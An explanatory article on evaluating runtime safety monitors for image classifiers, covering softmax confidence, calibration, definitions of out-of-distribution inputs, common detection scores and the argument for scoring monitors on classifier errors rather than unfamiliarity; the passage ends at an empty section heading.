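# How safety monitors for image classifiers are evaluated: detecting out-of-distribution inputs and dealing with wrong predictions

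## Classifiers, safety monitors and the basic scores

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "no entry". Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Cars, drones and medical devices use them, and a wrong label there can injure someone. A safety monitor, also called a runtime monitor or supervisor, runs beside the classifier and decides whether the rest of the system may act on each prediction. The monitor can also make mistakes, either accepting a wrong label or rejecting a correct one, so it needs its own tests.

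### From pixels to probabilities

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives and applies a simple function to them, very often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves the others alone. The values that come out of the intermediate layers are the network's activations. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and a formula named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits f(1) to f(K), the probability of class k is

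p(k) = exp(f(k)) / [exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(K))]

The classifier answers with the most probable class, and the probability of that class is its confidence.

Suppose a road sign classifier has three classes and produces the logits 5, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. If the first logit rises from 5 to 7, the confidence rises to 99%. Logits of 15, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 5, 2 and 1, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Softmax also has no way to express "none of these". The probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows, so the classifier labels even a picture of a cow as a road sign.

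### Confident and wrong

High confidence is weak evidence that a label is right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained to classify handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% in its predictions on random noise and 86% on real digits that it misclassified. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a small rise in one logit into a large rise in probability.

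Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the stronger result that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Past some point the scaled input stays in a single outermost region, where the logits grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest widens without limit and confidence rises with it.

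The theorem assumes inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a maximum, so it does not apply directly to images. Experiments in the same paper suggest that networks are still overconfident on unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and cars, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs from that collection. On pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, its average confidence was still 80%. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the new CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

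The common claim that neural networks are overconfident holds for some generations of models but not others. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct, and likewise for other confidence levels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the networks of that time poorly calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters used in older designs. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand classes, and found them underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One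 of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was more than twice as large.

In tests by Hekler and colleagues, blur, noise and similar changes to the images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, slightly in the recent models and strongly in the older ones. Rescaling the probabilities corrected calibration on ordinary images but made one recent model, EVA, worse calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

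A monitor needs a score that tends to differ between good and bad predictions, and good calibration doesn't guarantee one. A classifier that reports 90% confidence on every image and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which labels are wrong. A badly calibrated network, on the other hand, may provide a useful score.

### Why a second opinion is hard to get

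Safety engineers usually guard against an unreliable component by checking it against an independent one. For some functions this is easy. A monitor can use distance and speed sensors, for example, to verify that a vehicle can stop before it reaches an obstacle. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* that image classification rarely allows such a check, because usually no sensor or conventional program can confirm the label. A laser can measure the distance to a sign, for instance, but cannot distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign.

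Cross-checks between sensors do work for tasks that involve some geometry, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a later survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025). For example, a second camera can expose an object that a detector missed. The remaining option is a second neural network, or an ensemble of networks whose disagreement serves as a warning. The members of an ensemble have to be accurate, numerous enough and independent of one another, and independence is hard to achieve when they all learned from the same images and so missed the same rare conditions. Every extra network also has to process every image, and a drone or a car may lack the computing power for that.

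### The monitor's place in the system

Most research has therefore focused on monitors built from the classifier's own training data. At run time, the classifier receives an image and produces a label. The monitor computes a monitoring score for that prediction and compares it with a threshold. If the score is on the safe side of the threshold, the label goes on to the rest of the system. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm and the system discards the label.

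The response to a rejected prediction depends on the application. The 2025 survey lists handing control to a human driver and emergency braking as the usual reactions. Both carry risks, because a driver may need more time than the situation allows and a sudden stop on a motorway is a hazard. Some monitors propose a different label instead of only withholding the original one. Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should detect unfamiliar images or wrong labels, though the same mechanisms serve both purposes.

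Developers can build rejection into the classifier and train the two together, but any later change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole model. A separate monitor can be added to a trained network, and a different team can develop it. It can use the classifier's input, internal activations or output.

**Reconstruction error.** This type of monitor examines the input image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train the autoencoder on the same kind of images as the classifier, so it should rebuild familiar images well and strange ones badly. The monitor rejects an image when the difference between the original and the rebuilt version exceeds a threshold. It needs no access to the classifier, so it also cannot adapt to the classifier's weaknesses, and two classifiers that fail on different images would get the same alarms.

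*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that checks the neuron activations of a trained classifier. For each class, it records the lowest and highest value that each neuron in a chosen layer takes on correctly classified training images. These ranges form a box, or several smaller boxes if the values fall into clusters. At run time, the monitor accepts a predicted label only if the new image's activations lie inside a box for that class.

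Their worked example has a layer of two neurons. For one class, the training values range from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. If the classifier assigned that class to a new image with activations of 0.02 and 0.35, the monitor would accept the label. If the activations were 0.30 and 0.35, it would reject the label. A rejection means that at least one neuron's activation is outside its training range for that class. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because the box formed by these ranges also includes regions with no training images, and a misclassified image can fall there. The monitor accepts every image used to build its boxes, so measuring how often it raises false alarms requires new images.

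The simplest monitor uses the **maximum softmax probability** in the classifier's output, which is its confidence, as the score and rejects any prediction below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later methods to beat. It works despite the inflated confidence values described above because wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than right ones, even when both are high.

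Later comparisons often use a few other scores. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), divides the logits by a large constant and slightly changes the pixels to raise the confidence, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), is computed from the sum of the exponentials of the logits, so it keeps the logits' overall level, which softmax discards. In the paper's example, a familiar and an unfamiliar image had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), measures how far an image's activations are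 from the nearest class average, allowing for how widely the training activations spread in each direction.

### Counting a monitor's decisions

To test a monitor, an evaluator must first decide which predictions the monitor should reject. These are the positives, and the predictions it should accept are the negatives. A true positive is a correct rejection, and a true negative is a correct acceptance. A false positive, or false alarm, is the rejection of a prediction that the monitor should have accepted. A false negative is the acceptance of a prediction that it should have rejected. Evaluators compute four rates from the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

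| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of the predictions that deserved rejection which the monitor rejected |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of the predictions that deserved rejection which it missed; equal to 1 − recall |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of the acceptable predictions which it rejected |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of its rejections that were justified |

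A monitor can get perfect recall by rejecting everything, or a false positive rate of zero by rejecting nothing, so no single rate is enough to judge it. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 95% of the predictions should be accepted, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.

Precision depends on the mix of test images as well as on the monitor. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and half of 10,000 predictions should be rejected. It makes 4,000 justified rejections and 500 unnecessary ones, for a precision of 89%. If only 100 of the 10,000 should be rejected, the same monitor makes 80 justified rejections and 990 unnecessary ones, and its precision falls to about 7%. Test sets often contain a far larger share of bad cases than a deployed system would receive,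 so a monitor with high precision in a paper may have lower precision in deployment.

Papers also differ in which images they call "positive", which can mislead readers who compare them. The 2025 survey uses the convention above, but the papers on ODIN, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score treat the familiar images as the positives. Liang and colleagues report that ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test. That rate is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector let through, which is a false negative rate under the survey's convention.

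Researchers who compare methods over many datasets also need to know whether one method's lead could be due to chance. Demšar, in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended rank-based tests for this. For two methods, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between their scores by size and checks whether they favour one method more consistently than chance would. For three or more, the Friedman test ranks the methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Nemenyi test identifies the pairs whose average ranks are far enough apart to count as different.

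Two methods can differ in quality even when a statistical test finds no difference between them. *MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics, notes that the Nemenyi test is conservative and often misses real differences when there are few datasets. Its result for two methods can also change depending on which other methods are in the comparison, so *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) recommends testing each pair on its own, for instance with the Wilcoxon test.

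### An invented example with 1,000 images

The counts below are invented. A classifier labels 1,000 images, each belonging to a class it can predict. Of these images, 800 are in-distribution (ID), meaning that they resemble the training images. The other 200 are shifted, meaning that they show the same classes under changed conditions, such as fog.

| Group | Images | Rejected by the monitor | Accepted by the monitor |
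|---|---|---|---|
| ID, classified correctly | 720 | 36 | 684 |
| ID, classified wrongly | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| Shifted, classified correctly | 120 | 72 | 48 |
| Shifted, classified wrongly | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 208 | 792 |

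## What makes an input out-of-distribution

The example above separates images that resemble the training images from images that do not. The formal version of this distinction treats the training set as a sample from a probability distribution over images. An image is in-distribution if it comes from that same distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write D(ID) for the set of all in-distribution images and define the perfect OOD monitor m* as

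m*(x) = 0 (accept) if x is in D(ID), and 1 (reject) otherwise

This formula does not include the classifier, so two classifiers trained on the same photographs have the same perfect OOD monitor, even if they make very different mistakes.

### Why the definition leaves single images undecided

Nobody knows the training distribution, because developers have only a finite collection of images from it, and nothing in a new photograph identifies the process that produced it. Guérin and colleagues note that researchers therefore treat a dataset's test split (images held back from training) as in-distribution and choose or make another set to serve as out-of-distribution (OOD).

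Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no definition of OOD data in earlier work and wrote their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. They define a distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has almost none. For example, a collection of car pictures is OOD for a dataset of animals. The definition compares whole distributions, so it can't determine whether a single picture is OOD. It also requires almost complete separation, so the car collection would no longer qualify if one in ten of its pictures came from the animal dataset.

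An image can have a high probability density and still be OOD, so flagging only improbable images can miss OOD inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains how this can happen when the data have many dimensions. A Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, has its highest density at the centre. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian lie about 55 units from the centre, so a point at the centre would have the highest density and still resemble none of them.

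The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the meaning of "distribution" to the application. For most tasks, it recommends looking at labels, so that an image is OOD if its class is absent from the training data. Whether an image is OOD then depends on how specific the labels are. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes dog breeds missing from a cat-and-dog training set as "holes" in the distribution. If dachshunds are missing, the classifier can still correctly label one as a dog, but a breed classifier with no dachshund class has no correct label to give it.

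Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress applies to only one type.

### Five kinds of test image

Evaluators avoid defining "out-of-distribution" in general by using images that differ from the training data in a known way. Ferreira and colleagues used five kinds of these images in their 2021 benchmark.

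| Kind | Example | Does a correct label exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Novel class | A frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs | Not among the classifier's possible answers |
| Covariate shift | A familiar road sign in heavy snow | Yes |
| Noise | The same sign with speckled pixels from a minor sensor fault | Yes |
| Severe sensor anomaly | An entirely black image | No, because the content is gone |
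| Adversarial manipulation | A sign whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to cause a confident error | Yes, the original one |

The last column matters most for a monitor. The classifier cannot be right about a frog or a black image, so rejecting its answer loses nothing. It may still label an image correctly despite snow, noise or an attack, so a rejection may discard a correct answer.

The boundaries between the kinds are vague. Heavy enough noise, for example, becomes a severe anomaly. Guérin and colleagues distinguish adversarial images from ordinary corrupted ones by the attacker's intent to make imperceptible changes, and they ask whether a few extra errors caused by changing random pixels would count as an attack. They also treat sensor failures as covariate shift, which leaves three kinds instead of five.

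The term "semantic shift" is especially easy to misread because papers define it differently. In the 2025 survey by Ferreira and colleagues, it means known classes with unusual attributes or in unusual situations, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images were taken in summer. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term for novel classes and classifies adversarial changes as covariate shift.

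Researchers also disagree about whether covariate shift makes an input OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, so a good detector should accept it. Guérin and colleagues include blurred images in their OOD sets. In the invented example, the monitor rejected 140 of the 200 shifted images. Those rejections are false alarms under Zhang and colleagues' convention but justified under Guérin and colleagues'. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a third practice, which divides the shifted images by whether the model labels them correctly.

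### How bright is too bright?

Guérin and colleagues show the difficulty by changing only the brightness of photographs from the CIFAR-10 test split. They brightened the photographs in steps and tested a trained ResNet-34, a common type of image classifier, on them. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4.

There is no single step in this series at which the inputs become OOD. At a factor of 2, the classifier's accuracy has dropped by about 13 percentage points, but it still labels four in five images correctly. At a factor of 4, it is wrong most of the time but still far more accurate than random guessing among ten classes, which would be right 10% of the time.

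Individual photographs do not follow the averages either. The network recognises one of the cats at all four brightness levels but mislabels one of the frogs before any brightening. A dog at the highest level is so washed out that the paper asks whether it is "still a dog", so the image may not have a correct label at all. The paper's experiments use a brightness factor of 3 as the OOD condition, but a factor of 2 or 4 would have been just as defensible.

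### Three ways to draw the line

One option is to have people judge which images are OOD. Guérin and colleagues describe an OOD set for ImageNet by Wang and colleagues (2022), who had two annotators judge candidate images independently and kept those that both considered OOD. Requiring agreement removes some arbitrary choices, but it also removes the doubtful images, which are the ones the definition leaves unclear. Images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network. The set may also be too easy for the monitor, even if it is hard for the classifier.

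A second option uses the classifier's accuracy. The developer chooses a minimum, and any set of images on which accuracy falls below it counts as OOD. This definition is unambiguous once the minimum is chosen, but the classification depends heavily on that choice. In the brightness results, every brightened set is OOD with a minimum of 90%. With 75%, the images at a factor of 2 are in-distribution, and with 50%, only those at a factor of 4 are OOD.

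The rule also cannot classify a single image, because it applies only to sets. If an evaluator mixed equal numbers of the original photographs and the factor-3 versions, average accuracy would be about 74%. With a required minimum of 75%, the whole mixture would count as OOD, including the unmodified originals. Guérin and colleagues think such a rule could help detect when a deployed classifier is getting worse over time. A monitor that must accept or reject each image needs a rule that applies to single images.

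The third option is to count a new image as OOD if it lies outside the convex hull of the training set, and as in-distribution otherwise. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the outline that a rubber band would make around pins on a board.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows why this fails for images. It cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the earlier points unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions that is already about 11 trillion points, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

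Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also ran experiments. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet to compute 512 activations for each image, then kept a random selection of them. With 10 values, 92% of the CIFAR test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 21% with 20 values and 0% with 30, so by this criterion practically every test image is OOD.

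Guérin and colleagues' conclusion that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution goes further than the geometry supports. In many dimensions, a new sample from a Gaussian will usually land outside the convex hull of earlier samples, even though it comes from the same distribution. The finding that test images lie outside the hull of the training images therefore rules out the hull as a boundary, but it doesn't show that test images are statistically unfamiliar. Being outside the hull doesn't predict errors either, since Balestriero and colleagues stress that current networks perform very well there. Distance from the hull may still carry some information. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes test images as outside the hull by a "significant yet limited" amount.

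### Near-OOD, far-OOD and graded difficulty

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare looking for a boundary between in-distribution and OOD images to asking how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. They propose measuring the amount of shift instead. A common, coarser version of this idea divides OOD images into near-OOD, which resemble the training data and should be hard to detect, and far-OOD, which should be easy.

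For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues label two other collections of everyday objects near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a clear division by meaning, so for ImageNet they grouped datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. That detectors do worse on the near-OOD images is therefore a result of how the groups were chosen. The labels also vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues list iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as far-OOD for ImageNet, while the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD.

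Long and colleagues sorted images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, into eight levels of change in meaning and eight levels of change in appearance relative to ImageNet. They measured both with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each detector they computed the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random OOD image as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is chance. For most detectors, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest change in meaning to the largest. It barely changed for two methods, GradNorm and RankFeat. Long and colleagues suspect that these rely on low-level features that CLIP does not capture, in which case the scale omits features that affect how well some detectors work.

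Out-of-distribution inputs that look more like the training data are not always harder to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers of skin lesions on photographs that contained ink marks, which the training images lacked. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink looks more like a lesion. Across seven benchmarks, most of the 40 methods tested did worse when the unfamiliar object looked unlike the part of the image that the classifier relies on. One likely reason is that colour differences lie along directions in which the training activations vary widely, and the Mahalanobis score gives such directions little weight.

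Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, define difficulty separately for each classifier. They deal only with novel classes, which they take from ImageNet-21K. First they remove classes that overlap with ImageNet's own, such as "bear", because ImageNet already has "brown bear". From each remaining class they take 200 images and use 150 of them to compute a severity score:

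severity of a class = the classifier's average confidence on those 150 images

A class that the classifier cannot name is hard to detect when the classifier is highly confident on its images. Galil and colleagues sort these classes by this difficulty, called severity, slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, and pick the windows at the 0th, 10th and so on up to the 100th percentile, which gives eleven levels of difficulty, from 0 to 10. They test the classifier on the 50 images of each class that were not used to determine the level.

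They built such a benchmark for 525 ImageNet classifiers. Detection got worse as the level rose and was close to chance at level 10. One of the hardest classes is the viceroy butterfly, which differs from the monarch, an ImageNet class, by a black line across the hindwing. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

Few classes were that hard for every classifier. Most appeared at every level from 0 to 10 for at least one classifier, which is good evidence against any universal list of "hard" OOD images. For example, ImageNet-O, an earlier set of supposedly hard images, consists of images selected because they fooled one network, ResNet-50. All the other classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested did better on it than ResNet-50.

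Grading inputs by difficulty also shows differences that an average hides. For one large vision transformer, replacing the maximum softmax probability with ODIN raised the AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. For some other classifiers, ODIN made detection worse. The drawback of grading is that level 10 contains different images for different classifiers, so the level describes relative difficulty and does not provide a common test. The percentiles are also based on the classes in ImageNet-21K, and a road camera may record a very different mixture.

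### Operating conditions, training data and model scope

An engineer specifying a monitor needs to know both how unfamiliar an input is and why it is a problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible inputs using three overlapping domains.

The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. The idea comes from automated driving, and the European aviation safety agency has adapted it for machine learning, with restrictions on environment, location and time of day as examples. For a system that finds runways in images, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight and a fully visible runway, among other conditions. The **in-distribution domain** is D(ID) as defined above. The **model scope**, a term from Guérin and colleagues, is the set of inputs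 on which a particular classifier f gives the true label:

D(f) = all images x for which f(x) is the true label of x

Dario and colleagues derive three threats from these domains. An *operational design domain violation* is an input from conditions that the specification excludes. An *OOD threat* satisfies the specification but lies outside the training distribution. An *in-distribution error* is an input that resembles the training data but that the classifier gets wrong.

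A photograph of a road sign in fog could fall into any of the three categories. If the specification excludes fog, the photograph is a violation, and the operator should not have used the system. If the specification allows fog but the training set contained none, the photograph is an OOD threat, even though the classifier may label it correctly, and the developer should have collected more images. If the training set contained plenty of signs in fog and the classifier still misclassifies this one, the result is an in-distribution error, and more images of the same kind may not fix the model's weakness.

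The scheme places the in-distribution domain entirely inside the operational design domain, on the grounds that developers should collect training data to fit the specification. Existing datasets don't always fit it. In the runway dataset that Dario and colleagues used, only 7,868 of 12,212 training images met the conditions they checked, so they removed the rest before training. Dario and colleagues also class adversarial attacks as a source of in-distribution errors, since the changes are imperceptible, whereas Ferreira and colleagues and Guérin and colleagues count attacks as OOD.

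Dario and colleagues then match a type of monitor to each threat. They define "OOD monitor" more narrowly than usual, as a method that examines only the input or extra data recorded with it. Their example checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges fall within the ranges seen in training. They exclude signals from inside the classifier because, they argue, strange activations may come from either a strange image or the network's misreading of an ordinary one.

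Under this rule, the autoencoder that compares an image with its reconstruction is still an OOD monitor. The activation boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score, the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the energy score count as out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors, although researchers developed or tested many of them as OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues say evaluators should judge OMS monitors by whether the classifier's predictions were right.

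Guérin and colleagues also use the terms OOD and OMS for ways of evaluating a monitor, so one method can undergo both an OOD test and an OMS test. A reader who sees "OOD monitor" in a paper therefore has to check whether "OOD" describes the test images or the signal that the monitor uses.

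## Should a monitor find unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions?

A monitor may do well on an OOD test and badly on an OMS test, or the reverse, so the evaluator has to decide which result counts. Guérin and colleagues argue for the OMS test, in which a monitor succeeds if it rejects the classifier's errors and accepts its correct predictions, whether or not the images are familiar. Researchers who disagree point out that the classifier may label an image correctly by luck, and that nobody has labelled images of future conditions.

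### The perfect monitor for a given classifier

The perfect monitor for a classifier f accepts exactly the images in its model scope D(f), which are the ones that f labels correctly:

m*(x; f) = 0 (accept) if x is in D(f), and 1 (reject) otherwise

The goal of OMS detection is to approximate this monitor as closely as possible. Unlike the perfect OOD monitor, the perfect OMS monitor depends on the classifier. If a developer replaces the network, or retrains the same design and gets different weights, the scope and the set of predictions that a perfect monitor would reject probably change.

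Nobody can build this perfect monitor, because it would need the true label of every image, and a system that had those labels would not need a classifier. It is still useful as a standard for scoring. On labelled test images, the evaluator can compare the classifier's answers with the labels to work out what the perfect monitor would have done for each image.

In the invented example with 1,000 images, the two perfect monitors disagree on 200 of them if the shifted images count as OOD.

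| Group | Images | Perfect OOD monitor | Perfect OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, classified correctly | 720 | Accepts | Accepts |
| ID, classified wrongly | 80 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Shifted, classified correctly | 120 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Shifted, classified wrongly | 80 | Rejects | Rejects |

In the example, the perfect OOD monitor catches only 80 of the classifier's 160 errors and rejects 120 correct predictions. The imperfect monitor misses 60 of the shifted images, so it is a worse OOD detector. It is still better at stopping errors, because it catches 100 of them and rejects only 108 correct predictions.

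Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose nearly the same target, which they call "model-specific" OOD detection. They use it to settle the dispute over whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Rejecting every shifted image and accepting every ordinary one would be right if the classifier failed on all shifted images and no ordinary ones, while accepting every shifted image would be right if it never failed on them. Real classifiers get some images of both kinds wrong, so Averly and Chao say the detector should reject whichever images the classifier gets wrong.

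### The argument for scoring monitors on errors

The argument by Guérin and colleagues runs as follows:

1. A monitor exists to stop the classifier's errors before the rest of the system acts on them.
2. OOD detection is a stand-in for that goal. It relies on the belief that a network does well on images like its training data and badly on others.
3. The stand-in fails in both directions, because classifiers get some OOD images right and some in-distribution images wrong.
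4. Anyone with labelled images can count the errors directly.
5. When the real goal is easy to measure, evaluators should measure it, so they should test monitors on errors.

Accuracy usually falls as images become less like the training data, as it did when Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the belief behind OOD detection has some basis. But a monitor has to decide about individual images, and a drop in average accuracy is little help in judging any one of them.

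A monitor that rejects a correct prediction makes the system less available, while one that accepts a wrong prediction lets a hazard through. When an image belongs to a class the classifier never learned, every prediction is wrong, so the monitor can only make the second mistake. Wrong predictions on in-distribution images remain a problem whichever out-of-distribution images the evaluator adds to the test.

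Guérin and colleagues propose changing only how detectors are scored. They expect most methods designed for OOD detection to work for OMS detection without modification, and the datasets already have the necessary labels. They also want papers on error detection to test on OOD images, which such papers rarely do.

### How many errors a perfect OOD detector misses

To check whether the difference matters in practice, Guérin and colleagues used three in-distribution datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (the house numbers). They paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained novel classes from other datasets, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial attacks. They used each of the 27 pairings with both a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

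Evaluators can simulate a perfect OOD detector because they know which set each image came from. Guérin and colleagues rejected every image from the OOD set, accepted every image from the ordinary test split, and counted how many of the classifier's errors this caught. In the 18 scenarios with novel classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was even lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks. Precision was perfect for novel classes, because a classifier can't correctly label a class it never learned. It was considerably lower for the other kinds, because the networks still labelled many of the altered images correctly.

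The accuracies in the brightness experiment show where such numbers come from. The ResNet-34 misclassifies 630 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test split. Suppose an evaluator adds 10,000 OOD images and a perfect detector rejects exactly those.

| Added OOD images | Errors on them | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejections justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |
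| Brightness factor 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
| Brightness factor 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| Brightness factor 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |

The perfect OOD detector does worse on both measures as the shift gets milder. The result also depends heavily on the mix of images. With 1,000 novel images instead of 10,000, the detector would catch only 61% of the errors, because the 630 errors on ordinary images would make up a much larger share of the total. A recall of 0.93 therefore overstates the share of errors OOD detection would catch in deployment if unfamiliar images are rarer there than in the benchmark.

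### The best monitor depends on the target

No OOD detector is perfect, so a developer mostly wants to know which available monitor to use. Guérin and colleagues compared six: the Mahalanobis score, the activation boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, the maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and each of the last two combined with ReAct, a method that clips unusually high activations before computing the logits. They ran a Wilcoxon test on every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once with OOD images as the positives and once with the classifier's errors as the positives.

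The activation boxes clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see on errors. A developer who wanted to miss as few errors as possible might well have passed over the boxes after reading only the OOD results.

Other groups have found similar reversals with other data. In tests on ImageNet classifiers, Averly and Chao found that no single method was best at detecting all three kinds of input they studied: novel classes, misclassified shifted images and misclassified ordinary images. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest score they tested, often beat newer methods at detecting both kinds of misclassified images. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that methods based on a network's internal features detected OOD medical images better than confidence-based methods did, but were worse at detecting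 failures. Adding a feature-based detector to a diagnostic system could lower the accuracy of its predictions. *TrustLoRA* (2025), a paper on detecting failures under shift, cites earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which popular OOD methods made it harder to detect misclassified images in ordinary test data.

OOD detectors often react to changes in an image's appearance even when the classifier still labels it correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared the scores that seven detectors gave to novel classes and to corrupted ImageNet photographs that the classifier still labelled correctly. The detectors tended to rate the corrupted photographs at least as suspicious as the novel classes. At a threshold that rejected 75% of the novel-class images, all seven detectors discarded far more correct predictions on shifted images than on ordinary ones.

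In another example, from skin lesion experiments by Anthony and colleagues, purple ink on the photographs cut the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Across the four ink colours tested, the drop in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with how well the Mahalanobis score detected the ink. That figure is rough because there were so few colours, but an evaluator could not have used detection performance to tell which ink was reducing accuracy.

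The choice of target also affects how evaluators set the monitor's threshold. In OOD tests, they commonly set it to accept 95% of all in-distribution images, including misclassified ones. Averly and Chao instead set it to accept 95% of the correctly classified in-distribution images. Because misclassified images usually have lower scores, this allows a stricter threshold, which rejects more novel-class images.

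### Fitting a monitor only on correct predictions

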